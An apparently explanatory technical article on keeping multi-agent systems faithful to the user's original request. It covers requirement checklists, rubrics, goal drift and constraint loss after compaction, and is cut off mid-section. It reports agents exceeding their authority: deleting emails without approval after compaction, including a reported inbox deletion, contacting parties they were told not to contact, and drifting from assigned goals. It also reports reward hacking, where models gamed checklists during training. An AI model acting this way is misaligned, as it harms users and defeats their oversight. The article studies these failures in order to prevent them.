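# Tracing merged agent outputs back to the original user request

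## How a request is split, merged and partly lost

An AI agent, as the term is now usually used, is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a web search or opens a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step, repeating this until it has an answer. A multi-agent system divides one job among several agents. Companies build these systems because some jobs involve more reading than one agent handles well, and because several agents can search at once. However, most of the agents never see the user's message. One agent reads it and writes new instructions for the others, and the system then combines their results. Tracing the merged output back to the original request means establishing, for each thing the user asked for, which part of the output answers it or which logged action shows that the agents complied.

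A small purchasing job shows how the two can come apart. A user writes:

> Compare three suppliers of 200 office chairs in at most two pages. Give prices in euros including delivery, cite a source for each, recommend one under €50,000, and do not contact the suppliers.

A requirement is one thing that the result, or the way of working, must satisfy for the request to count as met. This message has seven:

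- R1: three suppliers
- R2: 200 chairs
- R3: at most two pages
- R4: prices in euros, including delivery
- R5: a source for each
- R6: a recommendation under €50,000
- R7: no contact with the suppliers

### From one message to three briefs

The orchestrator is the agent that reads the request, divides it into parts and assigns each part to a subagent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how such a system handles a query. A lead agent makes a plan, saves it to a memory outside its conversation, and starts subagents that search in parallel. It then combines their findings, decides whether to start more subagents, and passes the report to a separate agent that adds the citations. For the chairs, the obvious plan is one subagent per supplier, since supplier A's price doesn't depend on supplier B's.

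Systems split a request among several agents because of the limits of the context window, which is all the text a model can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text that the model learned from. Instructions, conversation and search results all take up room in it. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so there is still a case for giving each subagent its own window.

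That window starts nearly empty. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that a subagent starts without the parent's conversation unless it is a fork (a branch of that conversation). The parent can pass content to the subagent only as one string of text, and only the subagent's final message returns to the parent. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), whose agents write machine-checkable mathematics, isolates its subagents in the same way, though its orchestrator can attach background files such as a style guide or a list of statements already known to be false. The subagent does not have any information that the orchestrator leaves out of the instructions and files.

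A handoff is a message that passes work, results or instructions from one agent to another. *RobotUse* (2026) defines the outgoing half as a subgoal, its constraints and the relevant context. The subagent then reports the outcome, the reason for it and any unresolved issues. OpenAI's *Handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, to mean that one agent transfers the conversation itself to another, which sees the entire history by default. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager that calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the reply. The chair job follows the manager pattern. An agent that inherits the conversation can read the user's own words, but a subagent given a brief sees only the orchestrator's version of them.

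A lot therefore hangs on the brief. Anthropic recommends an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Its early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and in one case a subagent went off to the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Suppose the chair orchestrator does better than that and sends each subagent this:

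> Find the price in euros of 200 office chairs from supplier B. Cite your source. Write one page. Do not contact the supplier.

The brief lacks the words "including delivery", and the limit has changed from two pages for the whole comparison to one page per supplier. It still looks decent because it has an objective, a format and a boundary.

### From three reports to one answer

Long runs can also lose the user's words through compaction. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the system can replace the older part of the history with a summary so the agent can continue. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that Claude Code's summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. It also warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later.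 According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the most recent turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. This protects the user's request less than it might, because in a run that starts from a single message, the request is the oldest turn. A job that runs for many hours can fill a million-token window, though a chair comparison hardly would.

The merge combines the subagents' reports into a single output. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework that breaks a task into a tree of subtasks, the system composes a parent's result once all of its children have returned theirs, and the root's result goes out directly as the final answer. The framework checks beforehand whether the subtasks in each split cover the parent task, but the return of all their results doesn't show that the parent task is complete.

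The three chair subagents each return a finished one-page report.

| Supplier | Price in the report | Delivery | Price with delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €49,600 | included | €49,600 |
| B | €48,500 | €2,400 extra | €50,900 |
| C | €51,200 | included | €51,200 |

The merger, which may be the orchestrator or a separate agent, joins the three pages. It compares the reported prices, finds that the lowest, €48,500, is well below the limit, and recommends B.

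Four of the seven requirements hold. There are three suppliers (R1), the prices are for 200 chairs (R2), each report cites a source (R5), and no subagent contacted a supplier (R7). R3 fails because three one-page reports make three pages. R4 fails because the price for B leaves out delivery. R6 fails because the recommended supplier, B, costs €50,900 with delivery, €900 over the limit. The R4 failure caused the R6 failure. If every price had included delivery, the merger would have found that only A, which was already in the reports, costs less than €50,000.

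### A finished subtask and a met request

Each subagent did what its brief required. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) includes instructions for an orchestrator that audits its subagents strictly. The orchestrator may mark a subtask as completed only when the output meets all the criteria, and it then compresses the result into a short summary to save space. All three chair reports would rightly pass such an audit, because the brief for B was to find its price, and €48,500 is its price. The compression could make matters worse. If the report on B mentions that delivery costs extra, a summary such as "B: €48,500" leaves out the one remark that might have prevented the faulty recommendation.

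Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) document a real case of the same kind in *Lost in Delegation*. The user asked about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent returned 2015, which is correct for the song. In another case, the orchestrator described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted the guess. If the subagent had seen the user's question, it would at least have had a reason to stop at the novel.

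Other failures occur when agents produce separate outputs that do not fit together. In a case from *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between agents, a developer agent's own test showed that a piece of its code was missing, and a planner agent then wrote a command-line program that called the missing piece. R3 and R6 could fail in the same way because they are cross-branch requirements, meaning that no single subagent can satisfy or check them alone. The subagent for supplier B cannot count the pages of the other two reports, and it cannot recommend one of the three suppliers when it has seen only one.

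*SkillHorizon* (2026) calls the two things local completion and global delivery. It notes that an agent can copy a successful script's output exactly and still have its submission rejected because the value breaks a business rule at the receiving end. Similarly, the €48,500 is accurate on the page about supplier B but wrong in a comparison of prices that include delivery.

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a related but different problem, in which a plan fails even though the agents carry out every action correctly, because the planner was overconfident about whether the plan could work at all. The chair plan could have worked, but it left things out.

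### Where a requirement gets lost

A requirement may never enter the plan. For example, the orchestrator turned R3, the limit of two pages in total, into one page for each supplier, so no agent was responsible for the total length. A check that the subtasks cover the task might well approve this plan, since every supplier has its subagent.

A requirement may also enter the plan but be weakened or lost before it reaches the agent that needs it. The orchestrator's plan may have included "prices with delivery", but the briefs did not, so R4 was lost at the handoff. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss in a system where a coding subagent sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. In some runs, those instructions left out the exact names of the input and output fields, which a subagent can hardly guess. Compaction can also cause this loss. In the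 chair case, the loss is hard to notice because suppliers A and C include delivery in their prices anyway, so two of the three reports look just as they would have with a perfect brief.

Information can also get lost on the way back. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a subagent that could not open a World Bank page and did not report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

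Finally, the requirement may go unchecked after the merge. The merger applied the €50,000 limit in R6 to the wrong number, and a later check would have had to establish what the €48,500 includes. Some systems have a step at this point. The citation agent in Anthropic's research system works on the finished report, which would help with R5 but not with R3 or R6. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) goes further and suggests starting verifier agents with rubrics, which are checklists whose items carry weights or grades.

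These places are harder to tell apart in a real run than on paper. If the delivered result fails a requirement, either the final check missed the failure or there was no final check. A good final check could in principle catch earlier mistakes, though the agents may then have to redo the work. A three-page comparison looks the same whether the orchestrator forgot the length limit or the merger ignored it, so finding out which happened requires the plan and the briefs as well as the output. The division roughly matches an earlier catalogue of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, which, as Stojanovska and colleagues summarise it, covers specification, coordination between agents, and verification.

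### Stated, unstated and off the page

All seven chair requirements are explicit, meaning that the request states them in words. The user surely also has implicit requirements, which they expect the agents to meet but did not state. For instance, the three prices should be for chairs of comparable quality, and they should not come from a four-year-old price list. A checklist copied faithfully from the message would contain none of these implicit requirements. Srivastava and colleagues designed their benchmark to include this situation. Their simulated business user describes the task broadly and reveals the specifics only when the agent asks. Asking is a good remedy, but the agent first has to notice that something is missing.

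R7 also differs from the other six because it is a side constraint, a requirement on how the agents work or what they must leave alone rather than on what they produce. Side constraints can be explicit, like R7, or implicit. For example, the user did not forbid the agents to order the chairs, but would be astonished if they did. R3 sounds like a restriction, but it is not a side constraint, because anyone can check it by counting pages. Checking whether a subagent emailed supplier B requires the log of what the agents did, because the finished comparison will not show it.

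A side constraint also applies to every subagent, so it can be broken if even one brief omits it. In the chair example, R4 even gives subagents a reason to break R7, because the obvious next step for a subagent that can't find a delivery charge on a supplier's website is to write to the supplier.

### The four steps of tracing

Before any agent splits the request, the checklist lists its requirements, such as R1 to R7, so that each can be checked separately. Keeping it in view means preserving the list and the user's own words through compaction and including them in every handoff, so that the subagent for supplier B receives "including delivery". Matching connects each requirement to the passage in the merged result, or the logged action, that answers it. Sign-off records a verdict and the evidence for each requirement, so the €48,500 price is not enough to pass R6 until someone has established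 what it includes.

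## Turning the request into a checklist

A checklist gives a later checker something fixed to compare the merged result with. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, require a checklist to consist of yes/no questions about a given answer, such that the answer is acceptable if and only if every reply is yes. A list that leaves out something the user asked for can pass an unacceptable answer, and one that includes something the user never wanted can fail an acceptable answer.

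### Extraction step by step

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system in which a model first parses the task description into a goal, constraints and context, and a planner then divides the job. The planner also attaches verification criteria to each subtask before any agent runs. Criteria for single subtasks would still miss a requirement that spans branches, such as the page limit. The checklist therefore has to cover the whole request, and its writer should finish it before a plan exists, so that the plan doesn't influence how they interpret the request.

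Next, the writer splits the request into items that can each be true or false. "Good value" can't be settled that way, but "under €50,000" can. Splitting can also go too far. Suppose the writer turns R6, "recommend one under €50,000", into two questions:

- Does the comparison recommend one supplier?
- Is one of the suppliers under €50,000?

The faulty comparison from the previous section passes both items, because it recommends B and because A costs €49,600. R6 was meant to tie the recommendation to the price limit, and the split removed that link. The corrected item is a single question: does the recommended supplier charge less than €50,000 for 200 chairs, delivery included? The comparison fails this item because B charges €50,900.

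Each item then gets the user's exact words next to it. If no words support an item, it was probably invented, and any phrase in the message without an item has been left out of the checklist. *XIFBench* (2025), a test of instruction following in several languages, includes a similar check. GPT-4o extracted the yes/no requirements, and two annotators examined a 10% sample, partly to see whether the instruction explicitly stated each one. Quoting also shows where an item depends on interpretation. The words "under €50,000" do not mention delivery, and the corrected R6 takes that from "including delivery" earlier in the message. A user who meant the limit to exclude delivery can then correct it.

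The writer also marks each item as either a hard requirement, which must be met to fulfill the request, or a preference. All seven chair items are hard requirements. "Ideally from a local supplier" would have been a preference.

The last column of the list gives the evidence that would show whether each item was met. Filling it in early helps because some evidence, such as a log of outgoing emails, exists only if someone arranged to keep it.

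| Item | Question | User's words | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Does the comparison cover three suppliers? | "Compare three suppliers" | Suppliers named in the merged result |
| R2 | Is every price for 200 chairs? | "200 office chairs" | Quantity given at each price source |
| R3 | Is the whole comparison at most two pages long? | "in at most two pages" | Page count of the final file |
| R4 | Is every price in euros, with delivery included? | "prices in euros including delivery" | Each supplier's price and delivery terms |
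| R5 | Does each supplier have a source? | "cite a source for each" | Citations in the final file |
| R6 | Does the recommended supplier charge under €50,000, delivery included? | "recommend one under €50,000"; "including delivery" | The recommendation, plus the R4 evidence for that supplier |
| R7 | Did every agent avoid contacting the suppliers? | "do not contact the suppliers" | Logs of all emails, calls and web forms |

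Finally, the writer saves the list, with the original message, in a file that the working agents can read but not edit. If the user changes the request, the writer saves a new version. Regenerating the list whenever someone needs it would make scores less consistent. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model write three separate lists for each of 100 programming tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores typically varied by 0.081 from one list to another, but by only 0.020 when a judge marked the same work repeatedly against one list.

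### Yes/no questions and the requirement-following ratio

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) is an early benchmark built from such questions. Experts split its 500 instructions by hand into 2,250 yes/no questions, and a second expert validated each split. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive and each with a set opening, followed by a two-sentence summary. It yields eight questions. If even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no".

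Human judges agreed more when they used the questions. Three experts rated the answers to 50 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, then rated them again using the questions. Their agreement on which of two models had done better rose from 0.284 to 0.532, on a statistic where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts always used the scale first, so part of the gain may come from seeing the same answers a second time.

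In TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues published in 2024, a language model, rather than experts, writes the questions from the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that a list made this way may just repeat the instruction. That is a minor problem for tracing, because the list's main purpose is to repeat the explicit requirements faithfully.

Qin and colleagues sum up the verdicts in one number, the requirement-following ratio:

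> requirement-following ratio = items met ÷ all items

A benchmark score pools the items of all instructions before dividing, so an instruction with eight items counts four times as much as one with two. The faulty chair comparison meets R1, R2, R5 and R7, which gives 4/7, or 57%. But the ratio depends on how the request is split into items. R4 contains two claims, that the prices are in euros and that they include delivery. Listing them separately would give 5/8, or 63%, for the same comparison.

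The ratio also hides differences in importance. A chair comparison whose only fault is a third page scores 6/7. So does one whose only fault is that a subagent emailed supplier B, which the user had expressly forbidden and nobody can undo. The usual remedy is to weight the items, as *TOWER* (2024) does by arranging InFoBench's questions in a tree. But a weighted average still lets several small passes make up for one serious failure. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge that let small passes make up for a serious failure even without a formula. The list required a real NFL quarterback, neither answer had one, and the judge picked the answer that met four of the five items.

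It helps to report how often an answer meets every item, separately from the share of items met. Viswanathan and colleagues give both figures for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the FollowBench benchmark. At the hardest level, the model met 79.0% of the constraints, but only 54.4% of its answers met all of them. The second figure is closer to what a user with one request cares about.

### Checklists as a training signal

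Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists to train a model. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had four small models answer them, so that the answers varied in quality. A larger model read the answers, wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The model being trained then wrote two answers to each instruction. A judge model scored them item by item, with help from small programs for checks such as counting letters, and training favoured the answer with the higher weighted score.

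Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 78.1% to 84.1% on InFoBench's ratio, and from 71.4% to 75.3% on FollowBench's measure of answers that meet every constraint. Of the training methods compared, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. The researchers also tried TICK's method, in which the list's writer sees only the instruction. Comparing the lists by hand for 50 instructions, they preferred those written from sample answers 56% of the time and those written from the instruction alone 38% of the time. Models trained with the two kinds of list did equally well on InFoBench, but training with the lists written from sample answers gave better results on FollowBench.

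During training, a model can also learn to exploit gaps in a checklist. In early runs, the model sometimes gave a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which satisfied the items well enough. The researchers then added the same item to every list, at full weight, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and suit the context.

*OpenRubrics* (2025) describes another way to make checklists for training. A model writes a checklist by comparing an answer that people chose with one they rejected, and the researchers keep only the checklists that lead to the same choice. This method only works if someone has already picked the better answer, which is rarely possible for a new request.

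### Rubrics written after inspecting the files

In software work, the user's message often has too little detail to check a result against. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an agent search the code repository before it writes the rubric. For example, a model given only the problem description wrote an item about "code paths handling relational operators", but after looking at the files it named the class and the method to add. The rubric's items cover the extent of the edit, the requirements in the issue, "no-cheating" rules such as leaving the tests intact, and how the code should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A judge model then marks each proposed code change (patch) against the rubric without running it.

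The researchers tested the rubrics on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests. A coding model wrote 16 patches for each problem, and the researchers used the rubric to choose one. With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as the coding model, the chosen patch passed the tests on 54.2% of problems, compared with 39.6% for random choice and 50.2% for the best rival method. Perfect choices would have given 65.6%. When the rubric's writer could not see the files, the result fell by 1.4 points with this model and by 4.0 points with a weaker one, so seeing the files helped, but most of the benefit remained without it. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents.

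However, if a checklist item names the method to add, a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere in the code will fail it. The researchers had GPT-5 review cases where a patch passed the tests but scored low on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 46% of the rubric's objections to be of little use, for instance because they were redundant or required one particular fix.

Gerek and colleagues changed the instructions so that any correct solution should be able to satisfy every item. They then scored patches written by the projects' own developers. On average, these patches met 81% of the weighted items, and only 12% of the patches met every item. Some of the failures may be errors by the judge or real flaws in the patches. Even so, requiring every item to pass would have rejected 88% of the developers' own solutions, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a list for sign-off.

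Gerek and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could produce a "definition of done" before anyone writes code. They have not tested this. They also set the length of each rubric from the number of lines in the known solution, which nobody has at that stage.

For the chairs, the writer would first read the suppliers' public price pages and find that B charges €2,400 for delivery. The evidence for R4 could then name that charge. This is probably the safest use of inspection, because it makes an existing item easier to check without adding a new demand.

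### Recall and precision of extraction

Recall and precision measure how well a generated list matches a reference list, usually one that people wrote. Recall is the share of reference items that the generated list captures. Precision is the share of generated items that match something in the reference list.

Suppose a model writes eight items for the chair request. Five match R1, R2, R4, R5 and R6. The other three are a heading for each supplier, a professional tone and a conclusion. The list omits the page limit (R3) and the ban on contacting suppliers (R7). Its recall is 5/7, or 71%, and its precision is 5/8, or 63%. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), is 0.67.

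Zhang and colleagues measured this on a larger scale with *RubricBench*, which has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference and a human-written list of 2 to 10 yes/no items. Two annotators independently drafted each list from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts. The table compares lists generated by five methods with the human lists. Precision is 100% minus what Zhang and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

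| Method | Items per list | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 27.4% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 31.3% |

The gap also affects the verdicts. GPT-5.1 agreed with human preferences 54.6% of the time when using its own list, barely above chance, and 82.9% of the time when using the human list. Across seven models, the difference was between 22 and 28 points. Generating more lists did not close this gap. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two items drawn at random from the human list, compared with 58.0% with all of its own list.

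These figures probably overstate the problem for this procedure. The human lists include implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people, which don't belong in a list of explicit requirements. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs that mislead judges. They deliberately kept the human lists short, so a generated item missing from them isn't necessarily wrong.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) provides some evidence that explicit requirements are the easier part. Its pipeline drafts five lists, selects one and then improves it. One step breaks the user's prompt into requirements, marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered, and adds items for the gaps. This step added fewer than one item per list on average and left agreement with expert-written lists unchanged at 0.362, on a scale where 1 means that both lists rank a set of answers identically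 and 0 means no relation. A later step, which looked for flaws in deliberately weak answers, raised agreement to 0.388. The drafts seem to have already covered most of what the prompts stated, although with more than 20 items each they had plenty of room to do so. After two full rounds, agreement was still only 0.428, and the paper recommends that human experts always review the lists.

### How lists go wrong

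Models often omit some requirements and invent others in the same checklist. In one *RubricBench* case, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". The human-written checklist requires the answer to include an admission that this is unrealistic and a list of the cases it supports. The model's checklist omits this requirement and adds one for a specific software library that the user never mentioned. Under the model's checklist, an honest partial solution failed, while a converter falsely presented as handling everything passed.

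Invented items also tend to be needlessly strict. Zhang and colleagues graded samples of items and found that 13.7% of the model-written ones were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. Satisfying such items can make an agent's output worse. If the chair list required a photo of each chair, the photos could make the comparison longer than two pages.

A checklist item that combines two requirements can hide a failure to meet one of them. "Are the prices complete and properly sourced?" combines R4 with R5, and a checker who sees three citations may well say yes without noticing that B's delivery charge is missing. Lists drawn directly from an instruction often have this fault. In the manual comparison by Viswanathan and colleagues, such lists scored 68 out of 100 for keeping each item to one requirement, while lists written from sample answers scored 90.

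Easy items can outweigh the important ones in the score. The faulty comparison scores 6/8, or 75%, on the eight-item chair list above because it passes all three invented items, but the true figure is 57%.

For sign-off, it is better to delete items that aren't based on any of the user's words, however hard or easy they are, than to delete items that nearly every answer passes. Tkachenko and colleagues do something close to the second. In one step they ignore candidate items that every sample answer passes, and in another they remove items that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. That makes sense for ranking answers, but it is dangerous for sign-off. Most runs would obey R7, so this test would delete it, even though breaking it could do more harm than breaking any other item. The test would also delete useful "no-cheating" items for software. Gerek and colleagues found that these items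 barely separate patches that pass the tests from patches that fail, but a user would certainly want to know if an agent had weakened the tests.

### Who writes the list, and when

Having the orchestrator write the checklist takes the least extra work, since it has already read the conversation. But if it misreads the request, the same mistake ends up in both the plan and the checklist. In the case from Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator mistook a 2026 novel for a song. If it had also written the checklist, it might well have asked "Does the answer give the song's release year?" and then accepted 2015.

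A separate agent that sees the message and any attached files, but not the plan, avoids this. It may still miss the same things as the orchestrator if both run on the same model. Tkachenko and colleagues tried filling the gaps in one draft checklist with items from four other drafts by the same model. This added about three items per list but did not improve agreement with experts.

Only the user knows what they meant, and they can confirm seven short items in about a minute. But people reviewing a list mostly notice errors in the items it contains. Gerek and colleagues point out that reviewing existing items cannot reveal what the list left out, and that finding omissions requires someone to write down the requirements independently. For explicit requirements, the user's message can serve as that independent record if they check the list against it phrase by phrase. It helps less with requirements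 they never stated. Asking for confirmation every time would be tiresome, so it makes sense to save it for jobs where mistakes would be serious and for items the writer had to interpret, such as whether the €50,000 includes delivery.

Whoever writes the checklist should do so before the work starts. An agent that has just finished a comparison still has it in context, and the easiest questions to write are those the comparison already answers. For the chairs, it might ask whether each supplier has a one-page profile and whether the recommended supplier has the lowest listed price. The answer to both is yes, but neither question checks the two-page limit or the delivery charge. Zhang and colleagues kept their annotators from seeing any answers for this reason, although they did not measure how much worse the lists would otherwise have been.

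Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing one solution can shape a checklist. Under the rubrics of Gerek and colleagues, a correct patch outscored a failing one 87% of the time if it resembled the developers' own solution, and 76% of the time if it did not. The agent that wrote the rubrics could not see that solution, but it may have been in the training data of the agent's model. The researchers could not rule this out or show that it caused the difference.

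Viswanathan and colleagues got better lists by showing their model sample answers, but that model was given several answers of mixed quality and told to look for failures. The result may not carry over to an agent at the end of a job, which has only its own answer. If the work turns up something the list should have included, the agent can add it as a new item, note when and why, and leave the original items unchanged.

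## Keeping the request in view over long runs

Storing a checklist in a read-only file does not ensure that an agent still follows it many hours into a job. Within a single agent's run, a requirement can get lost in two ways. In dilution, the request is still in the context window, but later text has more influence on what the agent does next. In deletion, a compaction summary has replaced the user's message and left the requirement out. For example, an agent comparing chair suppliers might email supplier B because 80,000 tokens of price lists now follow the instruction "do not contact the suppliers", or because the instruction is no longer in the context. These problems need different remedies, but the email alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

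One experiment shows both effects. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took records of an agent's tool use, each about 100,000 tokens long, and added a side constraint to the first user message, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. They then gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, a request that tested the constraint, such as telling Sarah that the user will be late.

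| What the model had in context | Constraint followed |
|---|---|
| Full history, constraint never stated | 27.8% |
| Full history, constraint in the first message | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the constraint added after it | 99.7% |

The model can follow these constraints, since it did so almost every time when the constraint came last. When the constraint was at the top of the full history, dilution caused the model to fail about a quarter of the time. After compaction, it did little better than if the user had never mentioned the constraint. This separation between the effects of dilution and compaction is approximate, because the context in the last row is also much shorter. The percentages also leave out responses that the judge model could not classify.

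### Dilution: when the history outweighs the request

Researchers usually call dilution "goal drift". Arike and colleagues measured it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. News items and messages from stakeholders then pushed it towards the opposite goal. All the agents tended to drift more when the job was long and the pressure strong, though some kept to the goal much better than others. The experiments also suggest that drift occurs because agents increasingly match the patterns in their context as it grows, and by then the context is mostly a record of their own earlier actions.

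Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift from the way the fund's money was split:

> drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that work against it) ÷ total budget

A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. When pressured to abandon the profit goal, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini scored practically zero for all 30 steps.

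The result changed when the newer models took over a run that GPT-4o-mini had already led astray. The system prompt still stated the goal, and the models had ten steps to correct the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 steps pursuing low emissions as a temporary goal before it was due to return to profit. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in that version. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. A chair agent might similarly include delivery in every new price but never correct the price for supplier B.

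The effect depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first in the queue, most of the models recovered fully from the same kind of takeover. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than running a fund. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

An agent can also be misled by its own history. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change in the conversation. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. So if a user changes the request halfway through a job, saving a new version of the checklist is probably not enough. The agent should also get a message describing the change.

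### How often to repeat the request

Dilution can also begin with the user, who may give the request in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into parts, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. They tried two remedies, called recap and snowball. Recap adds a final turn that repeats everything the user has said, while snowball begins each new turn by repeating all the earlier messages. They ran each remedy ten times per instruction, on tasks involving code, databases, maths and actions.

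The two remedies restate the request at different times. A recap adds little text, but it arrives after the model may have settled on a wrong guess, and someone has to know which turn is the last. Snowball puts the whole request in front of the model before each decision, but the message keeps growing.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the effect of restating information at each step, though the information was a running count rather than a user's goal. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger one record at a time and had to number each line. With no added text, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before every record, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. It never lost count when the line "last valid counter = N", with the correct number filled in, also came before each record. When neutral filler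 of the same length replaced that line, the model lost count in 19 of 20 runs.

A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave the reminder one step after the first error, which occurred in 15 runs. In five of them the count never became right again, and in another it was right only briefly. Four recovered but later lost count again, four recovered for good, and one ended too soon to tell. When the reminder failed, the model continued from the wrong number in its previous line. This supports repeating a requirement at every step instead of once, at least when the history keeps leading the model away from it.

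Repeating more text isn't always better, however. When Serval repeated the full task rules before every record, all eight runs on one machine contained an error in spotting duplicate records within 25 steps. Without the repetition, none did in that stretch. The evidence is limited to a few runs of one small model, but it favours repeating a short line over pasting the whole checklist into every message. For the chairs, "prices include delivery; no contact with suppliers; two pages in total" would be enough, with the full list in the file.

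### Recitation

Recitation is a popular way to keep the request in view. The agent keeps a to-do list and rewrites it after each step, ticking off what it has done. This helps mainly because each new version appears at the end of the context, just before the model generates its next action, so the open items are always in recent text.

The idea is plausible, but there seems to be no published experiment that compares the same agent with and without recitation. Serval's experiment is the closest, but there the experimenter supplied the reminder and it was always correct, whereas an agent that recites writes its own reminder, usually by copying the previous one.

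Serval also tested what happens when a model copies from its own earlier output. He secretly added 10 to the count in one line of the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When the correct count was inserted before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A to-do list could go wrong in the same way. If "prices including delivery" becomes "prices" in the sixth version, the seventh will probably repeat the shortened wording, and the agent will tick off that item instead of the original. It is safer for the software around the agent to insert the open items from the saved checklist, and for the agent to update only the ticks.

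### Deletion: what a summary leaves out

Recitation cannot restore a requirement that is no longer in the context. In February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that she had told her agent OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it race through deleting her inbox. A Business Insider headline identified her as Meta's AI alignment director. Wang and colleagues, who cite both the post and the article, write that the deletions reportedly began after the large inbox triggered compaction.

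The researchers recreated the situation with a mailbox of 460 emails. The user asked gpt-oss-120b to go through it and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt, and the run continued from the summary with a message such as "Keep going". The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, wording the message differently each time, which gave 100 sessions.

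Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. When the user's first message after compaction restated the constraint, the agent deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

The compaction prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences and asks for any that the user mentioned, yet the summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions are not fully independent, because every five share a summary, but the gap is wide.

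The same researchers built CONPACT, a set of tests that measures this loss more broadly. They wrote 15 side constraints, three in each of five categories:

- Action: what the agent may do
- Information: what it may reveal or pass on
- Process: how it must reach an answer
- Preference: which of several equally good options to choose
- Output: the form of the reply

Each constraint was inserted into 50 long histories from each of three settings, giving 750 cases per setting. It went in the first user message except in tests of position. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries they both checked. The table shows how often each method kept the constraint.

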